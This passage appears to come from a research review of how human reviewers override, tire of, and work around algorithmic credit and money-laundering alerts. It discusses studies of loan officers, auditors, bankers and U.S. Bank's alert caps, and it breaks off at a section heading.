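All the full-year differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the spread in results. Soft information improves results by 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation. Conflicts of interest worsen them by 9.7% to 16.2% of a standard deviation, and signs of aversion and fatigue go with results that are 3.8% to 23.8% of a standard deviation worse. Even with controls for the month, the industry and the officer, the twelve circumstances together explain only about 3% of the variation in how much the officers added, so an employer couldn't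 use them to tell which individual overrides to trust.

The evidence for algorithm aversion is also indirect. One officer did say that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". But an officer who asks to see a bank statement isn't necessarily rejecting the AI's advice. He may not know how the AI assessed the statement, in which case asking for it is a sensible way to check an opaque recommendation. *Out of Balance?* (2025) found that more experienced loan evaluators were less likely to follow company guidelines that used a risk score to choose between a video call and a meeting in person. It is similarly unclear whether they were overconfident or had learned when a video call was not enough.

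### How much did the officers really add?

Nobody can observe what the loans would have earned on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have drawn on the credit in proportion to the limit and repaid just as reliably. If the AI suggested half the officer's limit, they assumed it would have led to roughly half the lending. An officer who lends more to someone who repays will therefore appear to have added value, and the difference in loan size alone explains about 37% of the variation in added profit. When they instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the AI's limit, most of the effects shrank and only two of the five signs of soft information remained significant.

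The estimate also undervalues the AI's refusals. For each loan the AI would have refused, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate. But they gave this hypothetical loan the real borrower's repayment record, so the estimate leaves out the benefit of avoiding someone who later fell behind. This may matter little at this company, which recovers nearly all its principal, but at a lender with heavy losses, avoiding bad borrowers would be most of the AI's value.

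The data are also limited to approved loans, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI recommends. If so, the missing cases are mostly ones that both the officer and the AI rejected, and leaving them out should not distort the comparison much. But without them, readers can't tell how selective the officers were. Officers approved about 11,000 loans that the AI had rejected, which could be nearly all of its rejections or a carefully chosen few.

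### What changed when defaults began to count

Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, and they had reason to care more about how many loans they approved than about the quality of those loans. From 1 July, half of an officer's evaluation was based on the default rate of the loans they had approved over the previous 12 months, and the other half on the number of approvals.

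The right-hand columns of the table show that notes about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before. The cost of a shared home province fell from 1.57 yuan to 0.31, which is no longer distinguishable from zero, and the cost of remote applications fell similarly. So officers may have become less lenient towards applicants from their home province once a default could hurt their own pay.

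Other problems became more costly, including falling behind on approvals and both signs of algorithm aversion. Busy hours, which had made no difference in the first half of the year, now cost 0.60 yuan. Chen and colleagues suggest that the officers relied less on the AI once they had more to lose from a bad loan, and that the added care tired them. Making reviewers answerable for defaults may have led them to catch more of the AI's mistakes but also to reject more of its good advice.

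The policy may not have caused all of this. It applied to every officer at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, the company also separated the lending department from the one that recruits borrowers. Chen and colleagues had to leave out loans with balances not yet due, which probably removed more of the longer loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

### When the reviewer has only the model's facts

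The Chinese loan officers could interview the applicant, but many reviewers have only the data the model used. Their overrides can help only if they can tell when the model is wrong. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this by asking 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to advise on whether to invest in personal loans. Each banker assessed ten loans from a set of 24 whose outcomes the researchers knew. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. They gave a first opinion, saw the AI's unexplained risk rating on a seven-level scale, and then gave a final opinion. Two randomly chosen answers from each banker earned €10 each if correct.

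The rating moved the bankers' advice closer to the AI's investment recommendation, but their final advice still differed from it in 30% of cases. These differences were not overrides, because the bankers had not seen the recommendation. Their final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Each loan either defaulted or didn't, so whenever the banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed in 30 of every 100 cases, and a 3-point gap means the bankers were right in 13 or 14 of those and the AI in 16 or 17. The bankers would have done about as well by tossing a coin whenever they were inclined to disagree. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice, but with so few bankers, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of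 about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

The bankers did make the advice more persuasive. In the second part of the study, bank customers were more likely to follow advice from a banker working with the AI than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier loans. Yet both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans these customers considered. A follow-up experiment suggested that customers trusted the banker for emotional reasons and did not expect the advice to be more accurate. A human reviewer whose overrides are no better than chance can therefore still benefit an organisation, though its customers may then trust the review more than they should.

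### Overrides that serve the reviewer's own views

Reviewers may also override a model because they prefer a certain kind of applicant. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an addition task or decided how much of a sum of money to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

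About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. Another third saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the first AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants earned no more with an AI than without one, although most would have earned more by always following the AI they had.

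The AI's influence was weak, but it changed whom participants chose. They favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also led them to choose fewer Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. So human oversight failed to stop the AI's discrimination, even though participants knew about it and rejected much of the AI's advice.

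Participants' own preferences, which they had stated beforehand, also affected their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the discriminatory AI more often when its grades matched their preferences. Their data also support a simpler explanation, because personal preferences had about the same effect on choices whether participants had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or none. People seem to have kept their usual preferences and added the AI's grades to them. The employer would still have to deal with that bias, but the AI would not have made it worse by giving people an excuse for it.

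A more worrying possibility is selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and disregard it otherwise. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research on this by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose participants received predictions of how well teachers would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert. When other evidence contradicted the prediction, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with civil servants, shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare-benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

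Selective adherence would be hard to detect in everyday reviews. A caseworker who clears a flag on one family and upholds a similar flag on another can usually find a reason for each decision. To detect the bias, someone would have to compare override rates across groups of claimants with similar scores and check which overrides were right.

### Would knowing the model's reasons help?

None of the field studies varied whether reviewers learned why the model had reached its recommendation. Costello and colleagues varied the lenders' freedom to adjust a limit. Yang and colleagues gave all their bankers a risk rating without reasons. Gaudeul and colleagues showed reasons to both groups that had an AI, using a plus or minus sign for each characteristic based on the feature-attribution method LIME. Comparing override rates between the studies wouldn't show the effect of giving reasons, because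 the tasks, the models and the reviewers' knowledge all differ.

The AI's reasons could matter most to reviewers who have their own information about a case. Suppose an AI has recommended a low credit limit for an applicant, and the loan officer learns that the applicant is being sued. If the AI's recommendation didn't account for the lawsuit, the officer should probably lower the limit further. If the lawsuit is already the reason for the low limit, lowering it again counts the same fact twice. An officer who sees only the recommended limit can't tell whether the lawsuit was included. But a list of reasons also gives a confident reviewer more to disagree with, including reasons that look odd yet have predicted default well.

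To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would have to give reviewers the same cases and scores, show the reasons to a random half of the reviewers, and count right and wrong overrides separately. The researcher would also need to know how every case turned out, but a lender normally never learns how a refused case would have turned out. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they, too, seldom found out whether they or the AI had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

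## What does a stream of mostly false alerts do to reviewers?

An investigator who has closed forty money-laundering alerts in a row as harmless may well examine the forty-first less carefully. This is usually called alert fatigue, a decline in attention or response to alerts after many have proved false or unimportant. Despite the name, investigators can neglect alerts for reasons other than tiredness.

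A reviewer who misses a real case may have learned that the system is usually wrong and so give its alerts little weight, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. She may need a lot of evidence before she believes she has found a real case, because such cases are rare. She may be tired after hours of decisions, or have so many alerts that she can spend only a few minutes on each. These causes should produce different patterns of mistakes, and they need different remedies.

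| Cause | When performance should suffer | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | After many false alerts from the same system, even on a fresh morning | Fewer false alerts, or separate queues for reliable and unreliable rules |
| Rarity of real cases | Whenever few cases are bad, even if no system picked them out | Clear guidance on what a miss costs; known bad cases planted in the queue |
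| Tiredness | Late in a long run of decisions, whether or not the alerts are accurate | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Shortage of time | When there are many cases per hour, even early in the day | More staff, fewer alerts, or less to read in each case |

A bank that confuses fatigue with distrust can waste money on the wrong remedy. If an investigator distrusts the system, a longer lunch break will give her rest but won't make her trust it more.

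### How much evidence should a reviewer demand?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell bad cases from honest ones and her threshold, which is how much evidence she requires before she calls a case bad. An employer could mistake one for the other. A reviewer with excellent judgement will still miss many bad cases if her threshold is high.

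Let *p* be the base rate among the cases she receives, which for someone who sees only alerts is the precision of those alerts. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of what she finds in the file, which is how many times more probable those findings would be if the case were bad than if it were honest. After reading the file, the odds that the case is bad are *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Calling it bad is worthwhile if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. She should therefore call a case bad when

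*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose 5% of alerts are real, so honest cases outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should uphold an alert even if the file contains no evidence either way, because the file's contents need to be only 0.95 times (19/20) as likely in a bad case as in an honest one. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, she should dismiss the alert unless the file contains something at least 3.8 times (19/5) as likely in a bad case as in an honest one.

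To see what this does to her results, assume that her impression of how suspicious a file looks follows a bell curve for honest cases and another of the same width for bad ones, centred 1.5 standard deviations higher. Someone with this ability who saw one honest file and one bad one would pick out the bad one about 86% of the time. With the best threshold for each situation, she would get these results from 1,000 alerts:

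| Alerts that are really bad | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Bad cases caught | Honest cases called bad | Alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.95 | 39 | 225 | 736 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8 | 22 | 48 | 930 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.2 | 483 | 313 | 204 |

In the middle row, she dismisses 93% of the alerts and misses more than half of the bad cases. She is rested, unhurried and making the best possible use of what she sees, though a manager might conclude that she had stopped paying attention. An employer who wants her to catch more bad cases should tell her that misses do more harm than she thinks, or send her better alerts.

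The bottom row has the same reviewer and the same costs, but half the alerts are real. She now catches 97% of the bad cases instead of 44%. An experiment in which half the cases are fraudulent could therefore make reviewers look much more vigilant than they would be at work, even with the same skill and effort.

### What is a "false" money-laundering alert?

People in banking often say that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. "False" here usually means that the bank closed the alert without reporting the customer to the authorities. But the bank's decision doesn't prove whether the customer is guilty. The investigator may have missed a crime or had suspicions too weak to justify a report, and a customer who is reported may be innocent.

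The first two rows of the table describe the same alerts, 95% of which are actually false. A bank that counted closed alerts as false positives would report a rate of 74% in one case and 93% in the other, only because its investigators weighed the consequences of errors differently. A supervisor who compared two banks on this figure couldn't tell whether one had a worse model or stricter investigators. The figure also depends on the stage at which the bank counts, since an alert that a junior analyst passes on may still end without a report.

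The 90 to 95% figure is therefore a better measure of wasted work than of the model's accuracy, and anyone who quotes it without saying what was counted is quoting a rule of thumb. To measure accuracy, a bank would have to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts at length, and it would still miss crimes that leave no trace in its records.

The same confusion can mislead the investigators. Suppose the reviewer in the middle row later learns that 22 of the alerts she upheld were real, but never hears about the 28 bad cases she dismissed. She counts those 28 as false alerts, so it seems to her that only 2.2% of alerts are real. If she takes that as the base rate, her best threshold rises from 3.8 to about 8.8, and she will catch only about 12 of the next 50 bad cases. That would lower her estimate again, so her distrust grows even though she reasons correctly at each step.

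This spiral comes from a calculation, and researchers have not observed it in a bank. It should be weaker in card fraud, where analysts learn about much of the fraud they missed. Money-laundering investigators get so little feedback that their idea of the base rate may come mostly from what their colleagues say and how many alerts those colleagues close.

### Auditors whose red flags are mostly false

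The most direct experimental evidence on false alerts in finance comes from auditors, who check companies' accounts. Many now use audit data analytics, software tests that look for odd patterns in the books and produce what auditors call red flags. Li points out in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey* that testing every transaction instead of a sample produces more anomalies than an audit team has the budget to investigate.

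An auditor who follows up a red flag has to put off other work, and may go over budget or offend the client. NC State (2021), describing research by the accounting professor Joe Brazel and his colleagues, adds that auditors can be punished for reasonable suspicions that turn up nothing. Investors bear most of the loss from a missed fraud, and it may come to light only years later, if at all. So an auditor who considers only the consequences for herself will demand more evidence before following up than investors would want.

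In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues varied how often an analytic tool's red flags were false (*Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, 2020). The auditors were less sceptical about the company's accounts when the false-positive rate was higher. Consistent rewards for scepticism made them more sceptical, but not when the rate was high.

Auditors who followed the formula exactly could also behave this way, so the result need not be a cry-wolf effect that money can't overcome. Suppose that missing a misstatement is five times as bad for an auditor as a fruitless inquiry, and that a reward makes the inquiry half as bad. If 5% of red flags are real, the likelihood ratio she needs before inquiring falls from 3.8 to 1.9, so evidence with a ratio of 3 now justifies an inquiry. If only 1% are real, it falls from 19.8 to 9.9, and the same evidence is still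 much too weak. The rates in this example are invented, but they show why a reward might work with a good tool and fail with a poor one.

The researchers varied the rate of false positives themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that false positives reduce scepticism. It is much weaker evidence that auditors become less sceptical than they should. The work was also slow to reach a journal, and a curriculum vitae of Brazel's that includes articles from 2025 still lists it as a working paper. It also lists a newer project on whether auditors respond differently to a tool's "false positives" and its "hit rates". That is a better test of irrational distrust, because a tool whose flags are 90% false positives has a 10% hit rate. If auditors followed up more flags when the tool was described by its hit rate, they couldn't be responding only to the odds.

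Rewards can also do harm. NC State describes three experiments on rewarding auditors who investigate a reasonable suspicion and find nothing, the first with 112 auditors who had three to five years of experience. The rewards made auditors more likely to follow up red flags in some circumstances but backfired in others. A firm might also get more inquiries without finding more fraud, because auditors who act on weaker suspicions will also investigate more honest clients.

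Experience seems to raise auditors' threshold for calling something fraud. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which a simple prompt helped experienced auditors detect deception but left students no better than chance. According to Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and learn over time not to raise false alarms. The researchers think that very experienced auditors unconsciously try to avoid false positives. If so, the auditors could still recognise deception but had become reluctant to act on it. Alternatively, the prompt might simply have made them concentrate. The students may already have been concentrating but not known what to look for.

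### Credit decisions through the working day

If reviewers tire, their decisions should vary with the time of day. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed a month of decisions in a large bank's commercial restructuring department, where business customers struggling to repay ask for easier terms. An algorithm alone handled about 65,000 simpler requests. The department's 30 full-time credit officers made 26,501 decisions on the rest, averaging 46 a day each, and approved about 40%.

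The chance of approval for a typical application was 36.3% before 11:00. Baer and Schnall estimated how it changed later in the day, allowing for loan size, the customer's credit rating, the officer and other recorded facts.

| Time of decision | Change in chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 11:00–11:59 | −3.1 |
| 12:00–12:59 | −4.0 |
| 13:00–13:59 | −4.2 |
| 14:00–14:59 | −2.3 |
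| 15:00–15:59 | +0.2 |
| 16:00–16:59 | −0.8 |
| 17:00 or later | −3.8 |

Approvals fell during the morning, recovered after the officers' lunch break, usually taken between 13:00 and 15:00, and fell again in the evening. Baer and Schnall interpret this as decision fatigue, in which tired people fall back on whatever decision takes the least thought. For these officers that was refusal, which they chose in most cases. Compliance investigators routinely close alerts, so when tired they would presumably clear suspicious customers more often.

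The researchers had to rule out other explanations, some of which had already cast doubt on a well-known study of Israeli judges who granted parole less often the longer they had gone without a break. One was that difficult cases came up at particular times. But the bank's software assigned cases, officers couldn't choose their order, and customers whose cases came up around midday were no less likely to repay than those in the early morning. Another was that officers put off approvals until after lunch because they take longer. Approvals did take longer, averaging 12.9 minutes against 11.2 for refusals, but allowing for the time spent on each case hardly changed the result. This check is crude because the bank recorded only when officers registered their decisions, so the "time spent" on a case included any lunch, meeting or phone call since the previous decision.

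For the same reason, nobody can connect the afternoon recovery to an actual break. The fall after 17:00 could also come from officers who are still working then hurrying to clear a backlog. The study shows a reliable daily pattern that fits tiredness, but no one has properly tested whether introducing breaks at a bank would help.

The pattern is also modest. If all decisions had been as lenient as those before 11:00, the officers would have approved an estimated 569 more requests, raising overall approval from 40.0% to 42.1%. Which officer decided mattered far more than the time of day. With the recorded facts held equal, one officer's odds of approving a request were nearly ten times those of the same-rank colleague Baer and Schnall used for comparison, while the odds at the least lenient time of day were only 17% lower than in the early morning.

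Baer and Schnall estimate that the lost approvals cost the bank $509,023 for the month, more than nine times an officer's average monthly salary. This total comes from 32 more loans that customers would have repaid, an average of about $15,900 each. The median balance was $3,570, so a few large loans probably make up much of the total. The estimate also assumes that approval itself made customers more likely to repay. Some of the difference in repayment may instead be because officers approved customers who seemed more reliable in ways the bank's database didn't record.

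Good and bad outcomes were both common among these officers' cases, unlike in a stream of mostly false alerts. The study therefore separates the effect of tiredness from the effects of distrust and of real cases being rare better than a study of a compliance desk could. It can't show whether tiredness does more damage when nearly every case is innocent.

### Busy days and Friday afternoons

A reviewer who is short of time should have the most trouble using information that takes time to digest, such as a customer's account of why she fell behind on her payments, and less trouble with a credit score. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, found this pattern in 49,680 loans that a large American credit union made between 2005 and 2008. The credit union's automated guidelines recommend refusing applicants with a credit score below 620 or a debt-to-income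 ratio above 45%, but loan officers can override a recommendation if they record their reasons.

Campbell and colleagues measured soft information by the share of words in staff notes that concerned the borrower's family, work and background or the feelings and impressions of those involved. They counted an officer as busy on days when her word count was in the top quarter of her daily totals for those three months.

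Normally, loans with more soft information turned out better. An increase of one standard deviation in soft information went with a fall of 0.26 percentage points in the share of loans the credit union wrote off, which averaged 2.2%. On busy days, that benefit nearly disappeared, and two other measures were worse than if the officers had used no soft information. Borrowers were about 1.2 points more likely to miss payments at the credit union (the average was 15.1%) and about 1.5 points more likely to default on any loan or go bankrupt (the average was 23.7%). Hard information, such as credit scores, was as useful on busy days as on others.

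The effect on write-offs was larger just before weekends. The same increase in soft information was associated with 1.05 points more write-offs for loans made after 16:00 on Friday or on Saturday than for loans made earlier in the week. Campbell and colleagues found no such effect after 16:00 on other weekdays, or earlier on Fridays. End-of-day tiredness should affect other weekdays too, so hurry or distraction is the better explanation.

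Long notes may reflect difficult borrowers rather than a busy day, because a complicated history takes more words to describe. But borrowers on days with long notes had similar credit scores and debts to other borrowers, and officers made more grammatical mistakes in their notes on those days, as distracted people might. The results also mostly held for call-centre officers, who received applications at random. Missed payments are a less reliable measure than the credit union's write-offs or the credit bureau's records of default, because the researchers detected them by searching for phrases such as "past due" in staff notes, and so relied on what staff chose to write.

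Officers with more experience at the credit union were less affected by busy days and other distractions. Soft information also did less harm when the officer who approved the loan had written most of the notes, presumably because she already knew what they meant. A bank whose reviewers are short of time might therefore do better to send a customer's later alerts to the reviewer who handled the earlier ones than to whoever is free.

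Private knowledge helped officers in the studies of overrides, but this result shows that the same kind of knowledge can make decisions worse when reviewers have no time to think about it. Large numbers of alerts take away that time. At the Chinese lender described earlier, overrides were also worse during busy hours.

### Do false alerts do more harm when nobody can explain them?

Another experiment with auditors is more relevant to flags that reviewers cannot explain. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues gave auditors a red flag for fraud from a test that the auditors had either developed themselves or inherited from someone else. Those who had inherited the test were less likely to follow up the flag, NC State (2025) reports.

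Most reviewers of AI flags, like the auditors who inherited their test, did not develop the tool they use. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between those auditors and the ones who developed their own test to a lack of psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. But people who develop a test usually understand it better too, so opacity may explain part of the gap, though the comparison can't show how much.

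Neither team separated the effects of opacity from those of the false-alarm rate. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues varied how often the flags were false, and Li and colleagues varied where the test came from. So these experiments can't show whether reviewers who understand their alerts tolerate more false ones.

There is good reason to expect that she would, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example come from two rules that produce 500 each. One rule is right 1% of the time and the other 9%, so 5% of all the alerts are real. If the screen doesn't show which rule caused an alert, the reviewer has to use the same likelihood ratio threshold of 3.8 for all of them, and she catches 22 of the 50 bad cases. If it does show the rule, and she knows each rule's record, she can require a likelihood ratio of about 20 for alerts from the less accurate rule and only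 2 for those from the other. She then catches 28 bad cases and wrongly upholds alerts on 52 honest cases, only 4 more than before. This requires someone to keep an accurate record of how often each rule has been right, but she doesn't need to know how either rule works.

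## How do reviewers and their employers work around flags?

Workarounds are actions that satisfy the system or the procedure without anyone judging the flagged risk on its merits. For example, loan officers can often change the data behind a score, and banks can change how many alerts their software produces. Unlike following, overriding or ignoring a flag, these actions change the flag itself or prevent it from appearing. A better explanation might change what people do if they use workarounds because they can't understand the flag, but it wouldn't remove the incentive for those who gain something by avoiding it.

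### Trying again until the score passes

At a major European bank, loan officers could not override the scoring system, but they could change an applicant's details and request a new rating. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, analysed 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The system rated each application from 1 (best) to 24, based partly on the income, costs, assets and debts that the officer typed in. It automatically rejected applications rated worse than a cut-off. The officers requested 442,255 ratings, an average of 1.83 per application.

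Loan officers had a financial incentive to try again. Bonuses could add up to 25% to their fixed salary and depended on the volume and terms of the loans, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving its rating by one notch. Officers therefore had the most to gain from retrying applications that had only just failed.

In 2008 the cut-off was 14. Applications first rated 14 took 2.09 attempts on average, and those first rated 15 took 3.23. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, moved the cut-off to 11 but left officers' performance targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off, with applications first rated 11 averaging 1.93 attempts and those first rated 12 averaging 2.76. Before the change, a 12 had passed comfortably and officers had seen little need to revise it.

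In one case from May 2009, a customer with a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000 applied to borrow €4,000 and received a failing score of 12. The loan officer raised the recorded income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which changed the score to 11, a pass. The officer then entered debts of €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

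Few revisions are so blatant, and an honest officer might also need several attempts to correct typing errors. Berg and colleagues used defaults in the first 12 months to distinguish correction from manipulation. If officers were only correcting errors, customers with the same final rating should have repaid equally well, regardless of how many attempts the officers had made.

| Loans | Default rate after one or two attempts | Default rate after more than two attempts |
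|---|---|---|
| Final rating 14, when the cut-off was 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Final rating 11, when the cut-off was 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |
| All loans, before the change | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All loans, after the change | 2.28% | 3.67% |

At ratings far from the cut-off, the number of attempts made little difference to defaults. This is evidence against the most obvious innocent explanation, that customers who need several attempts are riskier because their finances are complicated. If that were the reason, they should default more at every rating.

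Officers could have produced this pattern without lying outright. An officer who looks for mistakes only in rejected applications, and stops once the application passes, will correct the errors that hurt the customer and leave the ones that help. But defaults were also higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, and when they had lowered a customer's debts or costs. An officer can lower debts by leaving something out, whereas extra income needs a supporting document. Both findings suggest carelessness or deceit more than diligent checking.

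The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, so they could not have shown any of this. One risk-management system archived every attempt, but most officers didn't know about it and the risk department rarely used it. In the journal version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues report that manipulation was widespread, that low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year, and that the incentives behind it cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

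### Steering a system that has taken over the decision

People also change entries for reasons other than bonuses. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large banking group where software they call CleverLoan has made all decisions on private loans of up to $100,000 since 2017. They interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the software's supplier. Consultants enter the customer's details, receive a green or red decision within minutes, and pass it on. They can't change the decision, and only a few people at the supplier know the lending criteria.

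Consultants who had made these decisions themselves before CleverLoan felt that it had reduced them to data-entry assistants. Some inferred the system's criteria and adjusted the entries to meet them. One said it rejects people who have lived in Germany for less than a year, but changing one year to two can turn a red decision green because the software doesn't necessarily check the date. Strich and colleagues put the minimum stay at six months, so either the rule had changed, as the system's rules do, or the consultant had guessed it wrong and was falsifying some entries unnecessarily.

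These consultants regained some of their old influence and sometimes got a loan for a customer they liked. Colleagues who had moved up from the service desk, and had never decided on loans, described no such tricks. Some were glad they could show a disappointed customer that the refusal was final and came from the system.

The supplier can see when a consultant changes an entry after a red decision, and it introduced software to detect patterns of manipulation. The supplier's former chief executive said the company tolerates some manipulation. It reacts to a cluster of cases in one branch but usually does nothing about a single consultant. The bank bears any losses, so the supplier has limited reason to be strict.

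The interviews show that consultants manipulate entries and why they say they do it, but not how many do it or whether the customers they helped repaid. The study is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the scoring records, but much better evidence of motive, which Berg and colleagues had to infer from patterns in the data.

### Reporting everything to be safe

A bank that isn't sure whether a payment is suspicious can report it to the authorities and leave the judgement to them. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses a mathematical model to show how heavy penalties for failing to report can make this the sensible policy for every bank and leave the reports of little use to anyone.

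The model has one bank, one transaction and a government. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and monitoring gives it an impression, suspicious or innocent, that is usually but not always right. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate. If it uncovers money laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but it never penalises a report about an innocent customer. A bank that has monitored the transaction will therefore report it when

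*P* × *I* × *F* > *c*,

where *P* is the probability of laundering given the bank's impression, *I* the chance that the government would uncover laundering that nobody reported, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of transactions are laundering, that the bank's impression of a transaction is right 90% of the time, and that monitoring costs $40 and a report $100. Then about 32% of the transactions that look suspicious are laundering, against 0.58% of those that look innocent. The government does best to concentrate on reported transactions, so suppose it uncovers 55% of the laundering among those and 1% among the rest.

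If the fine is below $120,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring and risking the fine. Between $120,000 and $1.72 million, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. Above $1.72 million, the expected fine for not reporting is more than $100 even when a transaction looks innocent (0.58% × 1% × $1.72 million), so the bank reports everything. The government then learns nothing about a transaction from its report and has to spread its effort evenly. In this example, it uncovers 8.6% of all laundering instead of about 50%. It would have uncovered just as much with no reports, and the bank would have saved the cost of monitoring and filing.

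Takáts recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the highest fine that works to $3.44 million and the lowest only to about $151,000, which makes the range much wider. He also argues that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the government investigates those harder and the bank is already more likely to be caught.

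Takáts supports his model with US figures from the decade before his paper. Fines rose, banks filed more reports, and prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of its volume were stable. Regulators also complained of "defensive filing". These figures fit the model, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. The model also exaggerates the damage by assuming that a report tells the authorities only that the bank flagged a transaction. Real reports include a narrative, which gives the authorities some chance of distinguishing serious suspicions from precautionary reports.

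Italian data are more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then took some action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting until the penalty becomes excessive. It suggests that the Italian banks had not reached that point, and that a rise in reports alone doesn't show that banks are reporting excessively.

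### Capping alerts at what the staff can handle

A bank can also avoid judging suspicious payments by keeping them from its investigators. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, did this for years. FinCEN is the US Treasury bureau that enforces the rules on reporting suspicious transactions.

The bank's monitoring software scored account activity each month and also ran 22 rules over it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Complaint* (2018), the vendor had recommended setting the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts per month, whatever the level of risk. An account with a high score might therefore escape review because other accounts scored higher. The bank also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. Another setting blocked new rule alerts on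 an account for 90 days after an alert, even if that alert had led to a report to the authorities.

The caps let the bank avoid hiring more staff. It had about 30 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and one employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts depended increasingly on staffing levels alone. In 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin".

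U.S. Bank knew what it was missing because it had tested its alert caps. From 2007, investigators regularly reviewed a sample of alerts that fell just below the caps. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the previous year had led to a report. The rule of thumb in banking is that only 5 to 10% of ordinary alerts do. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because of the results.

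The 50% figure applies only to cases just below the limits, but later reviews also found many missed reports. When the bank reviewed its records, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity it had missed because alerts were suppressed. A limited review of three rules found that the 90-day setting alone had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

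Managers also hid the caps. The chief compliance officer removed references to them from a draft presentation for the chief executive, and staff generally told regulators about problems only when asked. FinCEN fined the bank $185 million and later fined its former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

Caps like these can make a monitoring system look better than it is. If the bank investigates only its highest-scoring accounts, its apparent rate of false positives will fall because a larger share of its alerts will lead to reports. Nobody can tell how many suspicious accounts the bank is missing without checking a sample of those the software left out.

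### Letting a model close the alerts

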